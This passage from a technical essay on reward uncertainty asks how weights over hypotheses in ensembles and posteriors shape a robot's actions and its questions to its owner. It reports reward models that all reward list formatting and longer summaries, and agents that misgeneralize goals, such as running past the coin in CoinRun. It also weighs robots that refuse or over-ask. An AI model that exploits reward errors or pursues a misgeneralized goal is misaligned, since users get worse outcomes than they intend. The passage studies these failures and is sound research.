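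That last score also depends on the weights, because the average and the spread both do. For clearing the desk, it is −0.7 with the posterior weights and −30 with equal weights.

Even using the lowest score in the ensemble requires the members' scores to be comparable. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the fit. If each member has its own constant, comparing their scores to find the lowest is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a training term that keeps the scores centred near zero.

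In one test, a language model generated many answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. The test measured how often a larger reward model scored that answer above an unselected one from the same language model.

| Win rate (%) | Summaries, 220-million-parameter scorers | Summaries, 3-billion-parameter scorers | Helpful dialogue, 3-billion-parameter scorers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
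| Single reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Average of five | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Average minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Lowest score | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |

The members of these ensembles also had different seeds in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Ensembles whose members shared their pretraining did less well. Using the lowest score beat using a single reward model throughout, but it beat using the average only for the smallest reward models. However, win rates measure ordinary quality, and a cautious rule is meant to prevent rare disasters, which this test didn't include.

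The more damaging result is that all five members shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the answers were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so the lowest score rose too. A worst-case rule can't correct an error that every member makes, which gives some support to methods that force members to disagree.

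According to Eisenstein and colleagues, work that soon followed reduced the computation that ensembles need by training small add-ons to a shared model or by averaging the members' parameters. Both approaches kept the shared pretraining that had limited diversity among members. Other researchers optimised against the worst reward within a calculated range of uncertainty, but that range covered only uncertainty due to the limited number of human comparisons. Some later methods used weights again, including HyRe and the method Wu and Lu use to choose among reward models.

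### Minimax regret over situations

Minimax regret is more promising when the uncertainty is about situations instead of goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train a policy against an adversary that chooses the training situations where the policy's regret is highest. A mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, so the adversary picks mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. These mazes distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, and nobody has to know in advance which mazes they are or how often they will occur.

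They prove that this works if training succeeds. A policy that can see which maze it is in could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and under any later mixture of those mazes.

The worst-case rule offers no such protection. If the cheese is walled off in some mazes, every policy scores zero there, and an adversary that looks for the lowest score can keep choosing those mazes without penalising the wrong goal. Regret in those mazes is also zero, because even the best policy scores nothing, so an adversary that looks for high regret chooses other mazes.

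In the experiments with cheese usually in the corner, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes distinguished the goals. With every regret-based method, agents learned the right goal at 1%, and with some methods they learned it at lower rates. But regret is hard to measure because it requires knowing the best achievable score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues usually estimated this from the highest score the agent had ever reached in a maze. In a harder game with keys and chests, high scores were too rare for that estimate to be reliable, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. That method did well when an algorithm supplied the exact best score.

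All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the mazes that distinguish the goals. The household robot has no such reward, so it would have to calculate regret under each hypothesis about the owner.

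## How lost weights change the choice of action

A robot that follows a worst-case rule can act without weights, but it will often refuse to act. The more common rule is to take the action with the highest expected value, which uses the weights directly. The first case where an unweighted list of hypotheses and a posterior lead to different behaviour is an agent that can't learn more before it acts.

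Such an agent doesn't need to keep its hypotheses apart. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, call it well known that its behaviour stays exactly the same if one average reward function replaces the whole distribution. The reason is that value is linear in reward. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The value of the policy under reward function $R_k$ is the sum of $d^\pi(s,a)\,R_k(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so with hypothesis weights $w_k$

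$$\sum_k w_k V^{\pi}_{R_k} = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a) \sum_k w_k R_k(s,a) = V^{\pi}_{\bar R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the weighted average of the reward functions. Whatever policy is best for $\bar R$ is therefore best in expectation. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same step to show that this policy also has the lowest expected regret under the posterior.

Wrong weights can harm this agent only by giving it the wrong average. In principle, it could learn the average without listing any hypotheses. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, and penalise the squared error of its predictions. The posterior mean, which weights each hypothesis by its posterior probability, minimises the expected squared error, so training pushes the network towards it. They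 prove that, under standard assumptions, the method approaches the Bayesian optimum as data accumulate. But someone has to supply the true rewards for the training tasks, and the people in those tasks must behave the same way as the people the system will later serve.

### The desk in numbers

With the posterior weights, the expected value of clearing the desk is $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 30 = 8$. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot clears the desk. With a weight of one half on each hypothesis, clearing is worth $5 - 15 = -10$, so the robot leaves the desk alone. If $q$ is the weight on the hypothesis that the papers matter, clearing is worth $10 - 40q$, which is positive only when $q < 0.25$.

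The robot's estimate is off by 18, but its owner loses only 8, the value of the clear desk that the robot should have provided. Many errors in the weights cause no loss. For example, a robot that sets $q$ to 0.20 when it should be 0.05 still clears the desk. An error causes a loss only when the right weight and the weight in use lie on opposite sides of 0.25.

A cautious engineer might welcome the refusal, since ruined papers are worse than an untidy desk. But there is a way to be cautious with the right weights. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses a policy from a posterior over rewards either by expected return or by a risk-averse criterion such as conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For the worst tenth at the desk, half of the probability belongs to ruined papers and half to a successful tidy-up, so the average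 is $-10$. That happens to equal the value under uniform weights, and the robot again does nothing. Here, though, the engineer chose the degree of caution. (A criterion like this needs the whole distribution, because the average reward doesn't contain enough information to calculate it.)

Uniform weights reduce expected value less when a compromise is available, as it was for the prudent agent in CoinRun. Suppose the robot can also stack the papers neatly, which is worth 7 if the owner wants a clear desk and $-2$ if the papers matter. Under the posterior, stacking is worth 6.55, slightly less than clearing. Under uniform weights it is worth 2.5, the most of the three actions. The robot with uniform weights therefore stacks the papers and loses 1.45 in expected value under the posterior, instead of 8.

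Stacking is not the best action under either hypothesis, and some researchers object to averages for that reason. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an early algorithm by Ramachandran and Amir that estimates the expert's reward as the posterior mean. Choi and Kim replied in 2011 that the best policy for this mean may be inconsistent with the expert's own behaviour, because the mean also includes many reward functions that fit the demonstrations badly. The mean can be wrong about what the expert wants, but a compromise that no single hypothesis recommends may still be the best choice for an agent that must act once and can't find out more.

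### Why counting members can make a robot reckless

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the posterior is 0.6 for the owner who wants a clear desk and 0.4 for the owner whose papers matter. Clearing is then worth $6 - 12 = -6$, so the robot should leave the desk alone. Now suppose nine of the ensemble's ten members assign clearing a positive value. The equally weighted average is $9 - 3 = +6$, so the robot clears the desk, at an expected loss of 6.

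Nine members can approve because a diversity objective doesn't reward disagreement about this action specifically. DivDis, for example, measures the dependence between heads over the whole target set. Nine heads could satisfy the objective by disagreeing about whether to water the plants, open the windows or move the chairs. If they all agree about the desk, the average counts that one opinion nine times.

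The number of ensemble members can by itself determine which action is chosen. Suppose exactly one member represents the hypothesis that the papers matter, and each additional member differs from the others only on questions unrelated to the desk.

| Members | Weight on the hypothesis that the papers matter | Average value of clearing | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | −10 | Leave the desk |
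| 3 | 0.33 | −3.3 | Leave the desk |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | Either |
| 5 | 0.20 | +2 | Clear the desk |
| 10 | 0.10 | +6 | Clear the desk |
| 20 | 0.05 | +8 | Clear the desk |

Nothing about the owner changes from one row to the next. The last row agrees with the original posterior, but only by coincidence.

Another DivDis setting directly affects the count. The third training term pushes each head towards an expected share of each label, which the user chooses. Suppose the labels are "approve" and "refuse", and the engineer expects 90% of the actions in the target data to be acceptable. If each of the ten heads approves 90% of those actions, an action gets nine approvals on average. If the heads are also independent of each other, as the objective requires, the number of approvals has a standard deviation of just under 1. With an expected share of 50%, the average would be five approvals. Lee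 and colleagues report that DivDis is not very sensitive to this setting. That is useful to someone who will select one head, but an average over the heads depends directly on the setting.

HyRe's results on natural shifts suggest that an equally weighted ensemble can still predict about as well as one with adjusted weights when no training term forces the heads to disagree.

### How large the error can be

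A simple bound covers all of these cases. Let $w_k$ be the right weights, $v_k$ the weights in use and $u_k$ the value of some action under hypothesis $k$. Both sets of weights sum to one, so whatever weight $v$ adds to some hypotheses it takes from others. The amount that moves is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(w,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |w_k - v_k|.$$

Moving one unit of weight from one hypothesis to another changes the expected value by at most the gap between the highest and the lowest $u_k$. Therefore

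$$\Big|\sum_k w_k u_k - \sum_k v_k u_k\Big| \;\le\; \big(\max_k u_k - \min_k u_k\big)\,\mathrm{TV}(w,v).$$

For clearing the desk, the range is 40 and the distance between the posterior and uniform weights is 0.45, so the bound is 18, which is exactly the change from $+8$ to $-10$. The bound is always exact with two hypotheses, because all the weight that moves goes from one extreme to the other. In the ten-member example, the distance is 0.3 and the error is 12, from $-6$ to $+6$.

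The same formula bounds the owner's loss when applied to the difference in value between the best action and the one the robot picks. The loss is at most the range of that difference times the distance, minus the margin by which the robot wrongly prefers its own choice. In the desk example, the bound is $18 - 10 = 8$. When all the actions have similar consequences, the range is small, so even bad weights do little harm.

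Uniform weights over $K$ members can differ from the correct weights by up to $1 - 1/K$, a maximum reached when one hypothesis has all the posterior probability. This maximum is 0.5 for two members and 0.9 for ten, so adding members increases the possible error unless the weights also improve.

The bound also shows how much error comes from leaving out a hypothesis. A small ensemble that samples the posterior faithfully will often miss the hypothesis that the papers matter. The robot then values clearing at 10 instead of 8, an error of 2 that doesn't change its choice. Uniform weights over both hypotheses produce an error of 18 and the wrong action. But if the papers that matter are irreplaceable, so that clearing them away is worth $-300$, the right value is $9.5 - 15 = -5.5$. The robot that missed the hypothesis still clears the desk, while the robot with uniform weights correctly refuses.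 So for a single action, a list that covers both hypotheses with bad weights beats faithful sampling when the unlikely hypothesis has high enough stakes.

### Weights without a common scale

It is much harder to learn whether the papers are worth $-30$ or $-300$ than whether they matter, because an owner who always acts in her own interest leaves important papers where they are in either case.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which differences between reward functions a given kind of data can't reveal, even in unlimited amounts. A person's choices between gambles, each offering different courses of events with known probabilities, determine the total reward of each course of events only up to a positive factor and an added constant. Error-free comparisons without gambles reveal even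 less, since they show only the order of preference.

The constant doesn't change how an average ranks the answers to a prompt, since it raises or lowers all their scores by the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues did have to control such constants before they could take the lowest score.

The scale factor can change which action the robot chooses. In a weighted average, each hypothesis contributes its weight times its reward, so doubling the reward has the same effect on the ranking of actions as doubling the hypothesis's odds. Even with the correct posterior of 0.95 and 0.05, the robot stops clearing the desk once the scale of the second reward function rises by a factor of about 6.3. At a factor of 19, the choice is the same as with uniform weights. An engineer could therefore recover the posterior exactly and still get the wrong action because one head's outputs are larger than the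 other's.

Human error can supply a common unit. Under the same model of choice as for the CoinRun demonstrator, a person picks the better of two options with probability $1/(1+e^{-c\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value, so more frequent mistakes indicate a smaller difference. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons reveal the scale if $c$ is known and data are unlimited, but they warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The method also works badly when the stakes are high. With $c = 1$, the owner would choose wrongly about once in 22,000 times at a difference of 10 and about once in ten trillion at a difference of 30, and no realistic data set could distinguish these rates.

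Moral philosophers have the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) recommend maximising expected "choiceworthiness". An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it, and the expectation weights each theory by one's confidence in it. Again, a theory's ranking of options, including gambles, fixes its numbers only up to multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant. Doubling one theory's numbers therefore leaves its ranking unchanged, but makes its differences between options count twice as much in the decision.

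MacAskill and colleagues show that using something on which two theories agree as a common unit can fail. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug gives a person nine more years, and the prioritarian takes the square root of years lived. Both theories imply that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. For a person who has lived 16 years, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian scale and $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{16} = 1$ on the prioritarian scale. For a person who has lived 64 years, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is only about 0.5. The exchange rate between the theories therefore nearly doubles if the older person serves as the unit instead of the younger one.

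Shared ground is more useful for setting a common scale when two views differ on a single question. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures, and they find it natural to give human welfare the same value in both. Likewise, if the robot's hypotheses agree about everything in the house except the papers, the value of a washed dish can set the scale for both. This is less likely to work for heads that training has pushed to disagree on as many questions as possible.

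Another approach rescales each theory by a statistic of its own ratings. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving all theories the same range between their best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance. They picture a theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for its rating of each option. Theories that rate all options equally have no influence on a decision and lie on a diagonal line. A theory's distance from that line measures its influence and is proportional to the standard deviation of its ratings.

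The desk example has only two actions, so both methods give the same result. Clearing becomes worth 1 under one hypothesis and $-1$ under the other. With the posterior of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is $+0.2$ and the robot clears the desk, although the true expected value is $-6$. The rescaling discards the fact that ruined papers are three times as bad as a clear desk is good. MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variance only for theories that have no common scale. They argue that equal variance can't be a general account of how theories compare, because one theory can have higher stakes than another.

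Their alternative is to treat versions of a theory with different stakes as separate theories and divide one's confidence among them. The robot could split the weight of 0.05 into 0.04 for papers worth $-30$ and 0.01 for papers worth $-300$. Clearing would then be worth $9.5 - 1.2 - 3 = 5.3$. This moves the scale problem into the weights but doesn't solve it, because if the two versions predict the same behaviour, only the prior can determine how the weight is split between them.

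### Selecting a head instead of averaging

Defenders of the covering set can answer that most of these objections apply to averaging the heads, which they don't recommend. DivDis selects one head instead. If it selects the correct one, the number of heads and the weights they would have had make no difference.

The scale stops mattering too, since rescaling a single reward function doesn't change the best policy. Skalse and colleagues find that, for most kinds of data, the differences between reward functions that the data can't reveal don't matter for computing a best policy. They exclude noiseless comparisons, which reveal only the order of preference, because that isn't enough when actions have uncertain results. They also assume that the system acts in the environment where it learned the reward. If actions have different consequences elsewhere, two reward functions that were equivalent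 in training can have different best policies.

The reply works if a person answers before the robot acts and the answer is relevant to that action. With two heads that disagree about the desk, one reliable answer about this desk is enough. With ten heads, it is less certain that anyone will ask about it. DivDis requests labels where the total disagreement between pairs of heads is greatest. If ten heads split five to five, 25 pairs disagree, but if only one head differs from the rest, 9 pairs do. Questions about plants and chairs could therefore come before the question about the papers, however valuable the papers are. The robot would then keep the head with the best record on those other questions, and that head may be wrong about the desk.

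The reply also doesn't cover the time before an answer arrives, because leaving the desk alone is itself a choice. It gives up an expected gain of 8 when the posterior is 0.95 and avoids an expected loss of 6 when the posterior is 0.6. Two heads forced to disagree would give the robot the same list in both homes.

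## How lost weights change when to ask a person

In the examples so far, the robot had to clear the desk or leave it alone. Suppose it can also ask the owner first, which takes some of her time and attention. The robot still needs the weights to judge whether asking is worth that, even though a clear answer would then make them irrelevant.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning an answer instead of before, leaving out the cost of asking. It is highest for an answer that reveals which hypothesis is true. If $w_k$ is the weight of hypothesis $k$ and $u_k(a)$ is the value of action $a$ under it, the value of perfect information is

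$$\mathrm{VPI} = \sum_k w_k \max_a u_k(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_k w_k u_k(a).$$

The first term is the expected value for a robot that learns the truth and then picks the best action, and the second is the expected value for a robot that has to pick before learning the truth.

Let $p$ be the weight on the hypothesis that the papers matter. A fully informed robot gains 10 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise leaves the desk alone, so the first term is $10(1-p)$. The second term is the larger of $10-40p$ and 0. The difference is

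$$\mathrm{VPI}(p) = \min\big(30p,\; 10(1-p)\big).$$

If $p$ is below 0.25, the robot would clear the desk without asking, so an answer prevents a loss of 30 with probability $p$. If $p$ is above 0.25, it would leave the desk alone without asking, so an answer lets it gain 10 with probability $1-p$. An answer is therefore worth 1.5 at the posterior weight of 0.05 and 5 at uniform weights. This value peaks at 7.5 when $p = 0.25$, where the robot is indifferent between clearing the desk and leaving it.

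The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that if an observation is free, the expected value of deciding after it is at least as high as that of deciding now. It is strictly higher if the observation has a positive probability of making another action better than the current choice. This is because an agent can still take the action it would have taken without the observation, so choosing the best action for each possible result can't do worse on average.

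The theorem requires the agent to update by Bayes' rule, then choose the action with the highest expected value, and to know in advance that it will do both. Asking must not change which hypothesis is true or what the actions achieve. The expectation uses the agent's own current weights. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a language-model assistant. If the assistant compares enough candidate actions, asking is never worse than acting immediately, before any penalty for asking is subtracted.

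The condition about the agent's own weights is the one that matters here, because a free hint can do harm if those weights are wrong. Only an answer that reveals the whole truth is sure to help whatever the weights were. Suppose the right weight on the papers is 0.8, but the robot uses 0.5 and asks whether the owner likes tidy rooms. Owners who want the desk cleared say yes 80% of the time, and owners whose papers matter say yes 20% of the time. After a yes, the robot lowers its weight on the papers to 0.2 and clears the desk. The right weight at that point is 0.5, which makes clearing worth −10. The owner says yes 32% of the time, so asking leaves the owner 3.2 worse off on average, although the robot expected a gain of 1.

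### Asking too often and not often enough

With the posterior weight of 0.05, and if asking takes 2 off the payoff, the robot should act at once, because an answer is worth only 1.5. A robot with uniform weights asks, because it calculates that the answer is worth 5. Its owner then gets an average of $0.95 \times 10 - 2 = 7.5$ instead of 8.

Without the option to ask, however, the robot with uniform weights would have left the desk alone, and the loss would have been 8. Because it can ask, an observer sees a robot that asks a little too often and then always does the right thing. Frequent questions can therefore hide bad weights until asking becomes too burdensome or the owner is away.

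| Cost of asking | Posterior weights | Uniform weights | Loss from uniform weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Asks: 8.5 | Asks: 8.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Clears the desk: 8 | Asks: 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Clears the desk: 8 | Asks: 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Clears the desk: 8 | Leaves the desk: 0 | 8 |

Uniform weights can also make the robot ask too little. If the right weight on the papers is 0.25 and the penalty for asking is 6, the robot should ask, because the answer is worth 7.5. With uniform weights, it values the answer at only 5, so it leaves the desk alone without asking and gives up 1.5. In this example, uniform weights understate the value of an answer whenever the right weight is between one sixth and one half.

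The mistakes get larger when many ensemble members agree about the desk. Suppose nine of the ten members favour clearing it, and the right weight on the papers is again 0.4. The robot values an answer at 3, so if asking has a cost of 4, it clears the desk without asking, which is worth −6. Asking would have been worth $0.6 \times 10 - 4 = 2$. The redundant members leave the owner 8 worse off because they make clearing look good and asking look unnecessary.

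Raising the stakes doesn't necessarily make a robot with uniform weights more willing to ask. If the papers are irreplaceable and clearing them away is worth −300, an answer is worth 9.5 at the posterior weight of 0.05. At uniform weights it is still worth only 5, because the robot already refuses to clear the desk and all it can gain from an answer is a clear desk.

Decision rules without weights don't value an answer sensibly either. Under the posterior, the answer is worth 1.5. Under the worst-case rule, it is worth nothing, because the robot can already guarantee 0 by leaving the desk alone, and it would still gain 0 if it learned that the papers matter. Under minimax regret, the robot should give up as much as 10 to ask, because leaving the desk alone risks a regret of 10, whereas a robot that asks regrets only what it gave up.

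### Which question to ask

Most questions reveal only part of the truth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate the value of a question $q$ as

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, V(w^{y}) - V(w),$$

where $V(w)$ is the expected value of the best action under weights $w$, and $w^{y}$ are the weights after answer $y$. Their agent subtracts the cost of asking, picks the question with the largest positive remainder, and acts once no question has one. The same calculation thus determines whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop. It uses the hypothesis weights to predict the answers and to choose the best action before and after each answer.

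DivDis only determines what to ask. For each unlabelled target input $x$, Lee and colleagues add up the differences between the heads' predictions,

$$\sum_{i<j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

and request labels for the inputs with the largest totals. The score contains neither weights nor the value of any action.

Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, also looks for disagreement. Its committee members were drawn at random from the predictors that fit the data, so their disagreement, unlike that of DivDis's heads, carried information about the weights.

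Expected information gain puts the weights back. It measures how much an answer will, on average, reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H\Big(\sum_k w_k P(y \mid q, h_k)\Big) - \sum_k w_k H\big(P(y \mid q, h_k)\big).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second term, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the true hypothesis, so a question about a coin toss scores zero. HyRe can use this score to choose which examples to label, and recalculates it with the new weights after every label.

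An answer that settles the desk question is most valuable at $p = 0.25$, where the robot is least sure what to do, but it carries the most information at $p = 0.5$. It carries 1 bit there, compared with 0.81 bits at $p = 0.25$ and 0.29 bits at $p = 0.05$.

A larger example shows how all three measures differ. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the papers matter or whether the owner likes her lamp on the left or the right, and it has four heads, one for each combination. The two lamp preferences are equally likely, but the lamp is screwed to the desk, so the robot can't move it. The robot can ask where she would like the lamp or whether the pile contains unpaid bills. For the lamp question, two heads give "left" a probability of 0.99 and the other two give it 0.01. For the bills question, the two heads on which the papers matter give "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the other two give it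 0. Each question splits the heads two against two, so four pairs of heads give different probabilities.

| | Lamp question | Bills question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between disagreeing heads | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| DivDis score | 3.92 | 2.00 |
| Expected information gain, posterior weights | 0.92 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Value of information, posterior weights | 0 | 0.75 |
| Value of information, uniform weights | 0 | 0 |

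The lamp question ranks first on disagreement and on information, but no answer to it can change what the robot does. The bills question is worth asking if the loss from asking is less than 0.75, because a yes, which comes 2.5% of the time, prevents a loss of 30. With uniform weights, even the value calculation would give the bills question a value of zero, because the weight on the papers would still be one third after a no, and the robot would leave the desk alone whatever the owner said.

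*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers may reveal a lot about them, but only asking about their arrival deadline helps the agent choose the flight.

### Where disagreement is enough

Lee and colleagues designed their score for picking one head from a few when labels are easy to get, and it works well for that. If there are only two heads and one is right, a label for any input on which they confidently disagree identifies the right one and so settles every action on which they differ. The lamp question was useless only because the lamp and the papers could vary separately across the four heads. With two heads, the robot could also have learned what to do with the desk from the owner's answer about the lamp.

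Their experiments support this. On images that join a handwritten digit to a car or a truck, one actively chosen label was enough to find the head with the higher accuracy. Choosing inputs at random took more labels, but the selected head performs the same either way. Lee, Williams and colleagues also compared ways to choose which examples to label for HyRe. Over 40 labels, entropy and expected information gain did only slightly better than random choice. A more sophisticated criterion saves little time when a person can label dozens of examples in a few minutes.

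Besides a short list of heads, the argument requires labels whose total burden on the owner is small compared with the value of the decision. If clearing a desk is worth 10 to the owner and answering each question takes away 2, asking sixteen questions would be absurd, because the answers would take away 32.

### When to stop

A user of DivDis fixes the number of labels in advance. An agent that calculates the value of information can instead stop once no further question is worth asking, but it may stop too early if it looks only one question ahead.

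For example, if HyRe's weights start uniform, the robot clears the desk only after two labels in favour of doing so. No single label can change its action, so the first label has zero value under the one-step formula, and a robot that looks only one label ahead never requests it. Two labels together are worth about 1.6 if the right head agrees with 73% of labels, the rate assumed in HyRe's update. Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. both look only one step ahead to keep the computation manageable.

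Dong and colleagues' agent gets its weights by prompting a language model for a probability distribution over what the user might want. It then simulates the possible answers to each question. They tested it with two models from 2025 on guessing games, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence was high enough.

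The exceptions include results from a game that mixed guessing an animal, worth 1, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With 0.05 deducted per question, the agent averaged 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10, it averaged 1.38 and the best alternative averaged 2.28. At 0.20, it averaged −0.96, while never asking would have given 0. An agent with calibrated weights that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the deduction should do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks. The shortfall suggests that the agent overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found its stated probabilities less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, but didn't test whether this caused the shortfall.

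The burden of a question also varies. *Value of Information* applies the same penalty to every question, which Dong and colleagues call a first approximation. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that rely on the same person. A question about one task uses attention that the other tasks may need, though the agent can keep working while it waits for the answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) adds that the value of an answer should depend on when it arrives during a long task. If the owner explains about the papers after the robot has thrown half of them away, the value of that answer is much less than 1.5.

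### Asking when the right hypothesis is missing

All these calculations assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when an agent has a single, wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on the usual CoinRun levels, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin moved. When a measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold, a second agent trained on such moved-coin levels chose the next move.

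Their first five measures used the probabilities the agent gave to its possible moves, such as that of the most likely move. With all five, asking a person improved performance, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the wall at the far right, after it had passed the coin. It seldom asked when it reached the coin, although the coin's position in the middle of the level was what differed from training. An agent that has learned only to go right isn't uncertain about its goal when it reaches the coin, even if it is uncertain about its next jump.

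Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which looks for observations unlike those in training. It did better than the five measures, but only about as well as asking at random times, which also clearly beat them. Random questions at least come early enough for the mentor to guide the agent to the coin.

To see how much better asking could work, Trinh and colleagues also trained asking policies on the test levels. The policy that saw the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A policy that saw only the original agent's internal features also did well, but it asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), apparently because it had learned to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the original agent doesn't represent the coin at all, which no choice of weights could have corrected. A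 list with a separate hypothesis for the coin, like the one Armstrong and colleagues used, gives the agent something to ask about, and this favours covering the hypotheses first. But Trinh and colleagues didn't test an ensemble, and they didn't include a penalty for asking in the agent's reward.

### Asking about rewards

Active reward learning starts from a posterior over reward functions and chooses questions to narrow it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a designer, Alice, whose flight-booking agent picks the right flight in training. Because it never wrongly picks an overnight flight there, she never tells it that she dislikes them, and it later books one to save money.

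Their method asks Alice to choose between candidate reward functions that pick different second-best flights, such as a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one. Her answer reveals a preference that the best flight in training couldn't. The method selects the candidates by expected information gain, using weights over a million possible reward functions. In tests with flights and a small grid world, these questions led to much better choices in new situations than random questions, and the advantage grew as uncertainty fell. However, the simulated person answered exactly as the method assumed, so the experiments tested the posterior under favourable conditions.

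In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) choose questions that help decide between plans. In one of their examples, a robot can collect food for only four steps and doesn't know which foods a person likes. Both of its plausible routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn instead of all four foods.

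To find such questions, the method samples reward functions from the posterior and computes a good policy for each. It then takes the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain and selects the question whose answer would reveal most about that difference. This filters out the lamp question, because the lamp stands in the same place whether the desk is cleared or left alone. The method can still waste a question when one policy is certainly better and only the margin is unknown. Without weights, it could not identify which policies are plausible or measure how uncertain the difference is.

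Sometimes only asking a person can separate the hypotheses. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. If the person paid no attention to the laptop during the demonstrations, every preference about it makes them equally probable, so the robot can't use the likelihood to tell those explanations apart.

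Their robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator did or didn't attend to that feature. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with people and a real robot arm, this recovered the person's reward function better than asking random questions or collecting more demonstrations without guidance. The robot uses weights to choose its question, since it asks about the most probable set of neglected features. But it doesn't consider how harmful a mistake would be, so it could pass over a feature that probably doesn't matter but would be disastrous to ignore if it did.

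### Language models that ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a direct calculation of value in their assistant, REVOIR. A language model proposes interpretations of a request and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The assistant asks a question only if the expected net gain from asking exceeds the value of acting now. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, with about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked and one that chose questions by information gain. The latter result supports the distinction between information and value.

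REVOIR often skipped the question when simulated users could easily correct its answer afterwards. The desk example shows why. If the owner could rescue the papers from the bin, reducing the loss from a wrong clearing from 30 to 3, asking would be worth 0.15 instead of 1.5 at the posterior weight. With uniform weights it would be worth 1.5 instead of 5, so the robot would still overvalue asking.

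Huang and colleagues avoid explicit weights by measuring how questions change an agent's success. They let the agent continue from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal, several times on its own and several times after a particular question. A small network learns to predict the difference in average success, and the agent asks when the prediction is positive. They also train the agent on these conversations, because a question helps only if the agent uses the answer well. An agent that misuses the answer can do worse than if it had never asked.

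With a four-billion-parameter model, this method had the highest average score in all ten settings tested, and it beat the best alternative by 13.2 percentage points on a travel task. One alternative used an estimated value of information to decide whether to ask. It raised the travel score from 26.7% to 49.2% but lowered the score on another task from 49.1% to 39.0%, so an estimate of value isn't reliably better than the model's default behavior.

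The method still depends on implicit weights. Huang and colleagues measure a difference averaged over the user goals in training, so each goal's frequency in training acts as its hypothesis weight. If the papers mattered to half the owners in training but to only one in twenty in real homes, the robot would learn to give up 2 units of value for an answer worth 1.5, just as the robot with uniform weights did.

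## How lost weights change the case for accepting an off switch

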